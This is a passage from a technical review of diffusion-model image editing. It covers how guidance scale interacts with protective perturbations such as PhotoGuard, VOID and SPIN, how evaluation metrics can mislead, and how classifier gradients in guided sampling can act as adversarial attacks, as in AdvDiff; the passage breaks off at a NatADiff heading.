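A person who edits a photograph usually wants the subject to stay recognisable and the change described in the prompt to appear. A perturbation can interfere with either, so robustness here can mean keeping the source's content or carrying out the prompt. A higher guidance scale $w$ may make the edit follow the prompt more closely but keep less of the content.

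### Keeping the picture or following the prompt

Prompt adherence conflicts with preserving the input image even without an attack. *Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing* (2026) compared edits of ordinary pictures at guidance scales $w=1$, 2 and 3. Raising the scale generally improved the match with the prompt but preserved less of the background. Hu and colleagues note a similar trade-off with edit strength.

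If a perturbation partly hides the source's content in the latent, raising $w$ could bring out the requested change while replacing what remains of the source. Guidance would then seem to repair the damage if the experimenter measured the match with the prompt, but to worsen it if they measured similarity to the source.

The same ambiguity affects tests of protective perturbations. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a protection succeeds if the edit either fails to match the prompt or looks badly degraded. Most studies instead measure how far the edit of the protected picture differs from the edit of the original. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was "make her a witch". The edit of the unprotected portrait had heavy make-up, while the edits of two protected versions had features such as a pointed hat. The two protected edits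 had very different values of PSNR, a measure of pixel similarity (14.50 and 21.32), but both showed a witch, so both protections had failed.

CLIP scores can mislead too. In another example, the prompt asked for a crown, and the unedited photograph had a higher CLIP score against the description of the finished edit than an image that showed the crown.

Dong and colleagues' definition does not consider whether the edited image still resembles the source. If the edit shows a convincing witch who no longer looks like the woman in the photograph, the protection counts as a failure because the image matches the prompt and has no visible flaws, even though the woman might well consider the protection a success. Recording this outcome requires a separate score for how much of the source is preserved.

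### When protection improves the edit

In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) found that edits of protected images often matched the prompt better than edits of unprotected ones. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with five fixed random seeds and left the guidance scale and edit strength at their defaults. In the first test, they used PhotoGuard to protect photographs from Flickr8k, a set of more than 8,000 captioned images.

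A language model rewrote each picture's caption in two ways. The "close" prompt changed a few details, for example replacing a girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin with a boy in a blue shirt going into a brick house. The "far" prompt described something unrelated, such as two cats on a couch. Tang and colleagues edited the protected and unprotected versions of each picture with the same prompt, then compared the results using the CLIP score and PAC-S++, a related measure of how well an image matches a text.

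They also used the model to change the style of paintings and of photographs from another set, Flickr1024. They protected these photographs with PhotoGuard again, and the paintings with Mist and with Glaze, which shifts an artwork's features towards an unrelated style. The table shows how often the edit of the protected picture matched the prompt at least as well as the edit of the original.

| Task | Protection | By CLIP score | By PAC-S++ |
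|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, close prompts | PhotoGuard | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Photographs, far prompts | PhotoGuard | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| Photographs, change of style | PhotoGuard | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Paintings, change of style | Mist | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Paintings, change of style | Glaze | 54.1% | 56.9% |

If protection had no effect on prompt adherence, the protected version would still adhere better about half the time. The results near 54% therefore show mainly that protection failed to reduce adherence. PhotoGuard's effect on style changes is much larger. Perturbations can reduce adherence when an attacker designs them to. The earlier attack on the denoiser's ResNet blocks reduced it by almost five CLIP points.

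Both scores measure only the match with the prompt, so a perturbation that completely erased the source image could produce similar percentages. Tang and colleagues include shared content in their definition of successful misuse, but their evidence of shared content is a set of example pictures.

They explain the effect by comparing the perturbation to the noise that diffusion models remove. On their account, the denoiser replaces noisy areas with prompt-guided content and leaves cleaner areas unchanged, so the prompt affects more of a protected picture. When they decoded the intermediate latents of one edit, those from the protected picture looked noisier at every step.

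They also replaced PhotoGuard's perturbations with Gaussian noise that had a standard deviation of 5 brightness steps out of 255. Average adherence still rose for both kinds of prompt and on both scores, so the effect doesn't require a carefully computed pattern.

This control is convincing, but the amount of noise alone probably can't explain the result. If the encoder kept the grain at the same size relative to the picture, the grain would be about a tenth as large as the noise the sampler adds at an edit strength of 0.3, and the two together would exceed the sampler's noise by less than 1%. The encoder may turn the grain into a larger change in the latent, or the grain may hide fine details that would otherwise keep the edit close to the source. Editing clean pictures at a slightly higher edit strength would show whether this has the same effect as the perturbation.

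Tang and colleagues never varied $w$, so their results don't show whether guidance contributes. If the perturbation mainly weakens the source's influence, a higher guidance scale could at first increase the protected picture's advantage in prompt adherence. The advantage should then shrink once edits of unprotected pictures also follow the prompt closely.

### A comparison of 25 protections

A larger experiment also found that most protections leave prompt adherence intact. *VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 existing protections with its own, also called VOID, all with a budget of 8/255 and an edit strength of 0.7. The table gives averages over five image sets and three editing methods: SDEdit, inpainting, and ControlNet, which adds constraints such as edges or a pose. Image similarity is a CLIP-based measure of how well the edit preserves the subject's identity.

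| Perturbation | FID | CLIP score with the prompt | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 5.6 | 26.55 | 0.93 |
| PhotoGuard | 23.2 | 27.01 | 0.85 |
| AdvDM | 39.9 | 27.07 | 0.85 |
| Mist | 48.3 | 27.39 | 0.81 |
| Smooth | 160.9 | 25.50 | 0.79 |
| VOID | 325.8 | 18.82 | 0.49 |

PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist all reduced image similarity, but edits of the images they protected matched the prompt slightly better than edits of images with added random noise. The same was true of 18 of the 24 existing protections. The increases in CLIP score were all below one point, so the absence of a clear drop matters more. Smooth, an attack that concentrates on the noisier steps, lowered the score by about one point, and VOID lowered it by almost eight.

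Qiu and colleagues also tested three ways of fine-tuning a model on protected pictures. Averaged over editing and fine-tuning, VOID had an FID of 365. Smooth, the best existing protection by this measure, had an FID of 113, and random noise had an FID of 14.

### How VOID attacks the encoder

Stable Diffusion's encoder produces two numbers for each coordinate of the latent, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The latent is then a random draw,

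$$z_0=\mu+\sigma\odot n$$

where $n$ is Gaussian noise and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Most protections try to move $\mu$. Qiu and colleagues estimated how sensitive each output is by its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a change in the input can grow. For the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1, this was 0.67 for $\mu$ and 5.59 for $\sigma$. Averaged over five encoders, the constants were 0.78 and 6.46.

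A factor below 1 seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Xue and colleagues that perturbations change the latent up to ten times as much as the pixels. The two measurements may be compatible, because a 512 × 512 picture has 786,432 colour values and its latent has only 16,384 values. If the Lipschitz constant refers to the total length of the change, a factor of 0.67 still allows the typical change per value to grow by a factor of 4.7. The rest of the difference could come from how each team scaled the pixels and latents.

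The added noise weakens a change in $\mu$ further. At $t=700$, Qiu and colleagues found that a protective signal retained only about 0.2 of its original size. VOID therefore aims mainly at $\sigma$, with a loss that adds up the standard deviations over all coordinates:

$$L_{\text{EUA}}=\sum_i\sigma_i(x+\delta)$$

The letters stand for encoding uncertainty amplification. Raising this loss makes the latent more random, and the finished edits often look like pure noise.

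The noising formula may explain why. After the sampler adds its own noise, the total noise variance is $\bar\alpha_t\sigma^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. At $t=700$ in Stable Diffusion, $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.08, so a $\sigma$ of 5 would make the variance slightly more than three times its intended value. A denoiser that removes only the expected amount of noise would leave the excess in the image.

This could be the whole explanation only if $\sigma$ were even larger. VOID's FID rose slightly, from 286 to 306, as the starting step went from 100 to 900, even though $\bar\alpha_t$ is only about 0.014 at step 900. Smooth's FID reached 158 at step 500 but fell to 7 at step 900.

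An obvious countermeasure is to use $\mu$ as the latent, without sampling. This would remove the noise from $\sigma$ but not any change the perturbation makes to $\mu$. Qiu and colleagues tested a more compute-intensive countermeasure, fine-tuning the encoder, decoder and denoiser to reconstruct the protected picture. In one version they also discouraged unusual values of $\sigma$. Both versions needed about 79 GB of memory and roughly two hours, and the edits were still severely blurred.

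### Flattening the guidance vector

VOID's second loss attacks guidance directly. It measures the standard deviation of the values in the guidance vector, averaged over steps and noise draws:

$$L_{\text{GSC}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\big[\operatorname{std}(\varepsilon_c-\varepsilon_u)\big]$$

GSC stands for guidance signal counteraction. The owner doesn't know which prompt someone will use later, so VOID uses a caption of the picture, generated by a captioning model, as the prompt. The attack then maximises $10L_{\text{EUA}}-L_{\text{GSC}}$, which makes the latent more random and the guidance vector flatter.

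Qiu and colleagues argue that the spread of the guidance vector's values matters as well as the vector's length. But they also found that the values average close to zero, so their standard deviation is nearly the vector's length divided by the square root of its number of coordinates. Reducing the spread therefore mostly means shortening the vector.

An editor could partly undo this by raising the guidance scale. If the perturbation halves the guidance vector without changing its direction, multiplying it by $w=15$ gives the same result as multiplying the original vector by 7.5. If the perturbation reduces the vector to zero, the guided prediction equals $\varepsilon_u$ at every scale, and the prompt has no effect. $L_{\text{GSC}}$ is therefore particularly worth testing at several scales. Qiu and colleagues tested sensitivity to the budget, the number of attack steps, the balance between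 the losses and the share of the picture that VOID may alter, but not to $w$.

An ablation that adds the parts of VOID one at a time shows that flattening the guidance vector is not the main cause of the damage. The table gives FID before and after adding the guidance loss.

| Test | Encoder loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average over editing and fine-tuning | 365.8 | 350.2 |
| Transfer to Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 365.7 | 384.6 |
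| Transfer to a latent consistency model | 370.2 | 398.2 |
| After purification with Impress | 263.4 | 284.1 |
| Stronger noise in editing and fine-tuning | 354.8 | 378.9 |

The guidance loss made the attack about 4% weaker on average but 5 to 8% stronger in the other tests. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the loss stops the perturbation from depending too much on the model used to compute it.

That may be right, but these changes are hard to interpret. At an FID above 350 the images are already useless, so a further rise of 20 has no obvious meaning. Latent consistency models normally use guidance distillation, which leaves no separate guidance vector for the attack to flatten during sampling, so the improvement on that model suggests that the loss also helps in some other way. Testing $L_{\text{GSC}}$ without $L_{\text{EUA}}$ would show what flattening the vector can do alone.

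The other parts of VOID make the perturbation less visible. A mask limits the changes to the half of the picture where a model of human vision predicts people are least likely to notice them. The mask improved the SSIM between protected and original pictures from 0.79 to 0.89 and lowered the average FID to 335. Keeping the best perturbation separately for different ranges of steps then raised the FID to 344.

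### Newer editors and purifiers

The damage was smaller on newer models with transformer denoisers. Qiu and colleagues computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on two FLUX editors.

| Perturbation | FID, FLUX.1 Kontext | FID, FLUX.2 Klein |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.6 | 11.1 |
| ACE | 12.4 | 7.3 |
| Smooth | 27.6 | 19.9 |
| VOID | 105.3 | 86.6 |

The FLUX edits had strong colour shifts and distorted content but did not turn into pure noise. On FLUX.1 Kontext, the CLIP score was 24.6 with VOID, compared with 28.4 with random noise, so many edits probably still followed part of the prompt. A perturbation computed on Stable Diffusion can therefore harm a newer editor, but less reliably.

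Qiu and colleagues also used VOID's two losses to attack purifiers, which clean images with a latent diffusion model before classification. They set the perturbation budget to 4/255 and did not use the visibility mask. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after purification.

| Purifier | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | VOID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCP | 77.6% | 73.9% | 74.2% | 0.11% |
| DBLP | 78.0% | 75.6% | 74.8% | 0.10% |

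Projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, barely reduced accuracy. VOID reduced it to about 0.1%, probably because the purifier itself damaged the picture. Robustness to standard attacks on classifiers therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to an attack designed for the diffusion model. The accuracy figures show whether the picture's content survives, but not whether a different guidance scale would have helped.

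### Experiments that vary the guidance scale

Published sweeps of $w$ mostly use clean pictures or generate images from text alone. The table compares three of these sweeps with the two experiments on protected pictures described above.

| Experiment | Perturbed pictures? | Guidance scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits from the PIE-Bench benchmark | No | 1, 2, 3 | Better match with the prompt, less background preserved |
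| Edits that Reddit users requested | No | 1 to 14 | No correlation with the match to the desired result |
| Text-to-image generation with SDXL | No | 5.5 to 20 | Most automatic scores rise |
| Edits of pictures with PhotoGuard, Mist or Glaze | Yes | Default only | Match with the prompt often improves |
| VOID's sensitivity tests | Yes | Not varied | Damage depends on budget and other attack settings |

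The Reddit result comes from *REALEDIT* (2025), which found a correlation of only 0.005 between the text guidance scale and CLIP similarity to a caption of the desired edit. A correlation mainly detects a steady trend, so similarity could still rise and then fall as the scale increases. But the result shows that a higher scale can't be assumed to improve prompt adherence in every editor.

*REALEDIT* also varied an image guidance scale, which is supposed to keep the result close to the input image. The scale's correlation with similarity to the input was slightly negative (−0.106), and image quality fell sharply above a scale of 3.

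An editor with two scales can respond to perturbations differently. InstructPix2Pix, for example, combines three predictions:

$$\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon_0+w_I(\varepsilon_I-\varepsilon_0)+w(\varepsilon_{I,c}-\varepsilon_I)$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ uses neither the input image nor the prompt, $\varepsilon_I$ uses the image, and $\varepsilon_{I,c}$ uses both. The image guidance scale is $w_I$, and the text guidance scale is $w$. At the first denoising step, perturbing the image cannot affect $\varepsilon_0$. If the perturbation changes $\varepsilon_I$ and $\varepsilon_{I,c}$ by the same amount $d$, the guided prediction changes by $w_I d$, regardless of $w$. A test that varies only $w$ could therefore miss the setting that matters most. This derivation covers only one step, and $\varepsilon_I$ and $\varepsilon_{I,c}$ may change by different amounts in practice.

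SDEdit-style edits have no image guidance scale, and as noted earlier, an attack on the encoder may leave $w$ little to amplify.

### Scores that favour strong guidance

Even a sweep on perturbed images could mislead if the score depends on guidance. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found this problem in text-to-image generation. On Stable Diffusion XL, most of the automatic scores it examined rose as $w$ increased from 5.5 to 20, even when the images became oversaturated or developed visible flaws. The exceptions were PickScore, which predicts human preferences, and AES, which predicts how attractive an image is.

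HPS v2, another model trained on human preferences, showed the bias for the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse".

| $w$ | HPS v2 |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 31.45 |
| 10 | 32.23 |
| 15 | 32.57 |
| 20 | 32.60 |

One cause is that strong guidance does make images match their prompts better. Another is that people often prefer bright colours, so models trained on their choices may give oversaturated images higher scores. For edits, none of these scores measures whether the source image's content has been preserved.

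The bias can hide an attack's effect or make it look larger. Suppose a clean edit has a CLIP score of 28 at $w=3$ and 31 at $w=10$, while the attacked edit scores 26 and 30. If we compared the attacked edit at $w=10$ with the clean one at $w=3$, the attack would appear to raise the score by 2 points. Comparing the edits at the same guidance scale shows that the attack lowers the score by 2 points at $w=3$ and by 1 point at $w=10$.

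Even the correct comparison may make an attack look weaker than it is if the score is near its maximum and no longer responds much to changes in the image. The example image gained 0.78 points on HPS v2 between $w=5.5$ and 10, but only 0.03 between 15 and 20.

*Guidance Matters* also gives a method for comparing guidance techniques fairly. If a technique uses the prediction $\tilde\varepsilon^*$ at some step, its effective guidance scale is

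$$w_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\langle\tilde\varepsilon^*-\varepsilon_u,\;\varepsilon_c-\varepsilon_u\rangle}{\lVert\varepsilon_c-\varepsilon_u\rVert^2}$$

This measures how far the prediction moves along the guidance vector, in multiples of that vector's length. Its average over all steps gives the fairest scale at which to run ordinary classifier-free guidance for comparison. Eight newer techniques all won less often against ordinary guidance at this matching scale than they had before.

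The same calculation could test Tang and colleagues' explanation. An experimenter would measure the guided prediction for the protected picture along the guidance vector of the clean one, using the same noise for both. An effective scale above $w$ would mean the perturbation acts partly like stronger guidance. The comparison is most meaningful in the first few denoising steps, before the two latents move far apart.

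### Designing a fair test

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled several of these factors in *SPIN*. They tested protections on 500 pictures, each with its original editing instruction and five different ones. They gave the protected and clean versions of a picture the same instruction and the same sampling noise, using seeds that had not been used to compute the perturbation. Two multimodal models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL, judged whether the edit had ignored the instruction or become badly degraded.

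SPIN, Gu and colleagues' protection method, briefly runs the editor and then creates several random continuations. It estimates the finished latent of each in a single step with the formula for the implied clean image, and perturbs the input image to move these estimates away from the latent of a normal edit. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and the original instructions, SPIN succeeded 90% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3 and 94% on InstructPix2Pix. With new instructions, the rates were 85% and 91%.

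These rates would be easier to interpret alongside the failure rate for clean images, because editing models sometimes fail to follow an instruction even without an attack. That failure rate may also change with $w$, so a test of guidance should count how often the edit succeeds on the clean image but fails on the protected one at the same scale.

SPIN's single-step estimates include guidance, so the scale used to compute the perturbation can also affect the result. For attacks like this, an experimenter should vary the attack scale and the edit scale separately. AdvDM and encoder attacks don't use $w$ when computing the perturbation, so one set of perturbed images is enough for every edit scale.

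The basic experiment would edit every picture at $w=1$, 3, 5, 7.5, 10 and 15, keeping the prompt, seed, sampler and edit strength the same. Let $P$ be the match with the prompt and $S$ the similarity to the source picture. For each scale, the damage is

$$D_P(w)=P_{\text{clean}}(w)-P_{\text{attacked}}(w)$$

$$D_S(w)=S_{\text{clean}}(w)-S_{\text{attacked}}(w)$$

A positive value means the attack reduced the score. If $D_P$ falls as $w$ rises but $D_S$ grows, guidance is recovering the requested change but degrading the picture. If both stay constant, the scale probably has little effect on that attack. Tang and colleagues' results correspond to a negative $D_P$ at the default scale.

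Both quantities also need a control with random noise of the same size, as Tang and colleagues' experiment shows. Subtracting the control's damage from the attack's would separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of adding any noise. People or multimodal models should also judge a sample of the images, with separate questions about the instruction, the source's content and image quality. This would catch cases where guidance raises the CLIP score while the image gets worse.

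The sweep should cover at least two edit strengths, because a lower strength preserves more of both the source image and the perturbation. Testing clean, noisy and attacked versions of 100 pictures with five prompts, three seeds, six guidance scales and two edit strengths would require 54,000 edits. At five seconds each, that would take about three days on one graphics processor.

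## Classifier gradients that steer sampling or turn it into an attack

Before classifier-free guidance, a separate classifier supplied the extra push towards a requested class. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) introduced this method, called classifier guidance, in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. At each step, the sampler moves the latent in the direction that raises the classifier's log-probability for the requested class $y$:

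$$z_{t-1}=\mu_t+s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{z_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid z_t)+\sigma_t n$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the result of the ordinary DDPM step before the sampler adds fresh noise, $p_\phi$ is the classifier's probability, and $s$ is the classifier guidance scale.

The classifier guidance scale $s$ is not interchangeable with $w$. With a perfect classifier, $w$ would equal $s$ if the denoiser didn't receive the class label, and $1+s$ if it did. Neither conversion holds in practice because real classifiers are imperfect and researchers rescale the gradients in different ways. The best value of $s$ was 0.125 in one of the experiments below and 150 in another.

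### Why the gradient can act as an attack

The update closely resembles projected gradient descent, which also moves an image along a classifier's gradient. An ordinary classifier has many directions in which a tiny change to the image greatly raises the probability of a class without adding any visible feature of that class. If the gradient points in such a direction, each guided step adds part of an adversarial perturbation.

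The denoiser may not remove an adversarial perturbation introduced by the classifier's gradient. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) suggest in *NatADiff* that this is because adversarial images often lie very close to natural ones. The denoiser pulls the sample towards natural images, while the classifier pushes it towards the nearest region classified as the requested class, and an adversarial image satisfies both.

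Making the classifier more accurate may not improve guidance, because its training loss depends on its probabilities and not on their gradients. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, show that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score leaves the probabilities, loss and accuracy unchanged but changes the gradient of each score by $\nabla g$. Their proof has a gap, because guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, where $g$ also cancels, so this particular change would not affect the sampler.

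A construction by Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, closes the gap. They add a fine ripple to the true class probability:

$$\hat p_n(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,\big(1+\delta_n\sin(n x_1)\big)$$

where $x_1$ is the first coordinate of the image. The ripple changes the probability by a fraction of at most $\delta_n$, but it changes the slope of the log-probability by about $n\delta_n$. With $\delta_n=1/n$, the classifier becomes almost perfect as $n$ grows, while its gradient stays just as wrong. In a 50-dimensional test, raising $n$ from 10 to 1,000 reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true class probabilities from about $2\times10^{-3}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$. The mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.34. With $\delta_n=1/\sqrt n$, the probabilities again became more accurate, but the gradient error rose from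 about 4 to about 300.

### When accuracy is enough

Sahu and colleagues also proved that an accurate classifier gives good guidance if it is smooth enough. Their theorem assumes that pixel values are bounded and that the requested class has a positive probability $P(y)$. At every noise level, the first and second derivatives of the classifier's log-probability must also stay within limits that the true probabilities satisfy. If the divergence from the true class probabilities is then at most $\varepsilon^2$, for small enough $\varepsilon$, the mean squared error of the gradient is at most of order

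$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon}{(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,P(y)}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. (This leaves out logarithmic factors.) Reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 therefore improves the guarantee by only a factor of 10, and Sahu and colleagues constructed an example showing that no better rate is possible in general.

For images, the guarantee is very loose, since a 128 × 128 colour picture has 49,152 coordinates. Sahu and colleagues also acknowledge that typical deep networks may not satisfy all the smoothness conditions. The theorem is more useful for choosing between classifiers. To test this, they trained two classifiers on noisy handwritten digits, using the same architecture but smoother activation functions in one. The smooth classifier reached 86.7% accuracy and the other 86.1%, with almost identical losses. The smooth one guided sampling better, as measured by a third classifier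 applied to the finished digits.

Their bound on the final sampling error contains the factor $s^2/P(y)^s$, which multiplies the error in the gradients. For one of 1,000 equally common classes, this factor is 1,000 at $s=1$ and 4 million at $s=2$. Like the bounds for $w$, this bound covers the worst case and is of little use for estimating typical damage.

### Training the classifier to resist attacks

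Kawar and colleagues tried to improve the classifier's gradients with adversarial training. They added Gaussian noise to each training image, perturbed the noisy image to fool the classifier, and trained the classifier to label the result correctly. The attack took at most seven steps and stopped as soon as it succeeded, because a full attack on a very noisy image could overwhelm the classifier early in training.

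Earlier work found that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers show features people associate with the class, such as its shape. Kawar and colleagues saw the same in their classifier at several noise levels. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, they compared it with an ordinary classifier also trained on noisy images. The table gives FID on CIFAR-10 for a denoiser that already received the class label.

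| $s$ | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.67 | 7.67 |
| 0.0625 | 7.65 | 7.62 |
| 0.125 | 7.62 | 7.58 |
| 0.25 | 7.65 | 7.60 |
| 0.5 | 7.87 | 7.79 |

The adversarially trained classifier did better at every scale above zero, but its best score was only 0.04 lower than the ordinary classifier's best. At $s=0.5$, both became worse than no guidance. A difference this small could easily come from the choice of random seeds, although its consistency across scales is some evidence that it is real.

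Results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, are more convincing. Without guidance, the FID was 5.91. The ordinary classifier reduced it to 2.97 at its best scale, $s=0.5$, and the adversarially trained one to 2.85 at $s=1$. FID relies on an image classifier, so guidance could improve the score by fooling that network. Kawar and colleagues therefore showed people 200 pairs of images, each pair made from the same class and seed. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the image guided by the adversarially trained classifier and 32.4% the one guided by the ordinary classifier.

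With an adversarially trained classifier, stronger guidance still made the images look more realistic but cover less of the variety in ImageNet. As $s$ rose from 0 to 4, the share of generated images that fell within the range of real ones increased from 0.70 to 0.89, while the share of real images that fell within the range of generated ones dropped from 0.65 to 0.39. The ordinary classifier showed nearly the same trade-off.

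### Guidance from off-the-shelf classifiers

Training a special classifier for each diffusion model takes a lot of compute, and most available classifiers were trained only on clean images. Training-free guidance uses one of these existing classifiers. At each step, it gives the classifier the estimated clean image $\hat z_0$ instead of the noisy latent, then backpropagates through the denoiser to compute the gradient.

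Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, argue that this makes guidance more vulnerable to adversarial gradients. They proved that averaging a loss over Gaussian noise makes it smooth, even if the original loss is not. If the loss is never larger than $C$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope of the average cannot exceed

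$$\frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

A classifier trained on noisy images learns something close to this average, so noise limits how steep its loss can be, whereas a classifier trained on clean images has no such limit. The limit loosens as sampling removes noise, with the maximum slope rising from about $1.6C$ at $\sigma=0.5$ to $16C$ at $\sigma=0.05$. Even a noise-trained classifier may therefore have unreliable gradients in the last steps. The proof doesn't show that any particular off-the-shelf classifier has a steep loss, so Shen and colleagues rely on experiments for that.

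In one experiment, a standard ResNet-50 classifier guided a diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird". The classifier's loss fell to a low level even in a run where guidance failed. Another experiment compared a noise-trained classifier with an off-the-shelf one by following each one's gradients for 1,000 steps from random backgrounds, without a diffusion model. Only the noise-trained classifier produced recognisable birds.

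Shen and colleagues apply several random changes to the model's estimate of the clean image, such as shifting, resizing or recolouring it, and average the gradients. Averaging should mostly cancel perturbations that depend on exact pixel positions while preserving visible features such as a wing or beak. With this change and a better rule for step sizes, the CLIP score for text-guided ImageNet images rose to 27.7, compared with 25.9 for the best earlier method. They used one CLIP model for guidance and a larger one for scoring, which reduces the risk that adversarial perturbations produced the higher score. They concede that adversarial gradients can't be eliminated without training.

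In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the gradients become unreliable as noise is added. They use "robust" for a classifier trained on noisy images, whereas Kawar and colleagues use it for one trained against attacks. Their classifiers detected the attribute "female" in 64 × 64 photographs of celebrities. The accuracy of the classifier trained on clean images fell to chance before a quarter of the noising steps had passed. A quarter of the way through their schedule, the image still has about 88% of its original contrast, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.48.

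They also measured how much the gradient changed between neighbouring steps when the underlying noise stayed the same. Using the implied clean image restored most of the accuracy and made the gradients steadier, but they still varied more than those of the noise-trained classifier. Vaeth and colleagues therefore replaced each gradient $g_t$ with a moving average:

$$\nu_t=0.99\,\nu_{\text{previous}}+0.01\,g_t$$

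The average starts at zero, so guidance is weak at first. If the gradient never changed, the average would reach 10% of the gradient's size after 10 steps and 63% after 100. This slow start is useful because the first gradients come from images that are almost pure noise.

Without the implied clean image or averaging, guidance pushed the samples too far for the diffusion model to recover, and it produced no usable images. With both, the best setting was $s=150$, which gave an FID of 13.9 against real pictures of the requested class, better than the noise-trained classifier achieved at any scale tested. In a simpler test with drawings of sports balls, the share that the classifier recognised as the requested baseballs rose from 29.6% without guidance to 91.1% at $s=15$. The guiding classifier also measured this accuracy, so an adversarial image would count as a success. The class-specific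 FID, which is better evidence, fell from 155 to 19.

With the noise-trained classifier, raising $s$ improved the class-specific FID until about $s=40$ and then worsened it. With the clean-trained classifier and averaging, the FID against all the photographs levelled off over a wide range of $s$, then worsened above $s=500$.

### Higher accuracy without better images

A separate classifier for evaluation can still miss the problem. In *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, Lee and Lee (2026) guided ImageNet models towards 143 bird species. Classifier-free guidance steered each image towards a broad class, such as hummingbirds, while gradients from a species classifier steered it towards a particular species. They varied the multiplier on the classifier gradients, which corresponds to $s$ rather than $w$.

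For DiT, a latent model that predicts noise, stronger guidance raised the share of images that a second classifier assigned to the right species from 26.6% to 29.6%. The FID against real photographs of the requested birds hardly improved, from 38.1 to 36.7, and many of the pictures had similar poses and dark backgrounds. The FID against ImageNet as a whole more than doubled, from 6.7 to 14.2, though that alone could mean that guidance had successfully moved the images towards unusual species. JiT-H, which predicts the clean image directly, had an FID of 32.9 against the real birds when its accuracy was also 26.6%, and the FID fell to 30.6 as guidance grew stronger.

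Lee and Lee attribute the difference to what each model predicts. A denoiser that predicts noise must compute the clean image using the division described earlier, which greatly amplifies errors at noisy steps, and the classifier then takes that image as input. The algebra alone doesn't prove their explanation, because if two models could estimate the clean image equally well, the one predicting noise would make a proportionally smaller error in its noise prediction, and after amplification both clean images would have the same error.

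Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained small networks that differed only in whether they predicted clean data, velocity or noise. The networks generated points near two crossed lines in a 512-dimensional space, guided by a classifier at a fixed strength of 10. The share of points that stayed near the lines was 93.3% with clean-data prediction, 21.5% with velocity prediction and 0.5% with noise prediction.

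### AdvDiff

An attacker can use the same weakness to generate images that fool a classifier. The attacker keeps the prompt or label for the true class but steers sampling with the classifier's gradients for a wrong class. This produces a new image instead of a perturbed photograph, so no limit on per-pixel change applies. The attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong answer while a person still sees the right object.

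*AdvDiff* does this in two steps. In the first, the sampler makes an ordinary denoising step with classifier-free guidance towards the true class $y$, then moves the result towards a wrong class $y_a$:

$$z_{t-1}^*=z_{t-1}+s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{z_{t-1}}\log p_f(y_a\mid z_{t-1})$$

Here $p_f$ is the probability given by the classifier under attack. The scale $w$ controls the pull towards the true class, and $s$ controls the push towards the wrong one. (The paper's main formula uses $w$ as defined here, but its algorithm uses Ho and Salimans' version, which is one lower.)

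The second step changes the starting noise. After a complete run, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient on the finished image $z_0$ and adds it to the noise that produced the image:

$$z_T\leftarrow z_T+a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\,\nabla_{z_0}\log p_f(y_a\mid z_0)$$

where $a$ is a third scale and $\bar\sigma_T^2$ is a variance from the noise schedule. The sampler then starts again. On ImageNet, the attack used up to five runs with $s=0.7$ and $a=0.5$. Unlike SAGE's search for harmful starting noise, this update does not pass the gradient back through the sampler. It assumes that a change which would help in the finished image also helps when added to the noise, and the method depends on it less than on the first step, which already achieves high success rates.

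The table shows how often the images fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. FID compares the images with real ones, and without an attack the same diffusion model had an FID of 12.3. DiffAttack is an earlier method that perturbs the latent of an existing image.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 88.4% | 20.5 |
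| *AdvDiff*, one chosen wrong class | 99.8% | 92.4% | 16.2 |
| *AdvDiff*, any wrong class | 99.5% | 94.5% | 22.8 |

Adversarial training barely helped, probably because it prepares a classifier for small changes to real photographs and these images contain no such change. Images aimed at one chosen class transferred unevenly to other networks, fooling a ResNet-152 20.5% of the time and BEiT, a vision transformer, 78.8% of the time. The version of the attack that accepts any wrong class fooled both more often (52.0% and 81.5%) but had the worst FID in the table.

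Larger values of $s$ and $a$ strongly affected the success rate, and extremely large ones produced unrealistic images. Guidance in the early steps contributed little, because the classifier could not classify the noisy images. This agrees with the accuracy measurements by Vaeth and colleagues.

### NatADiff

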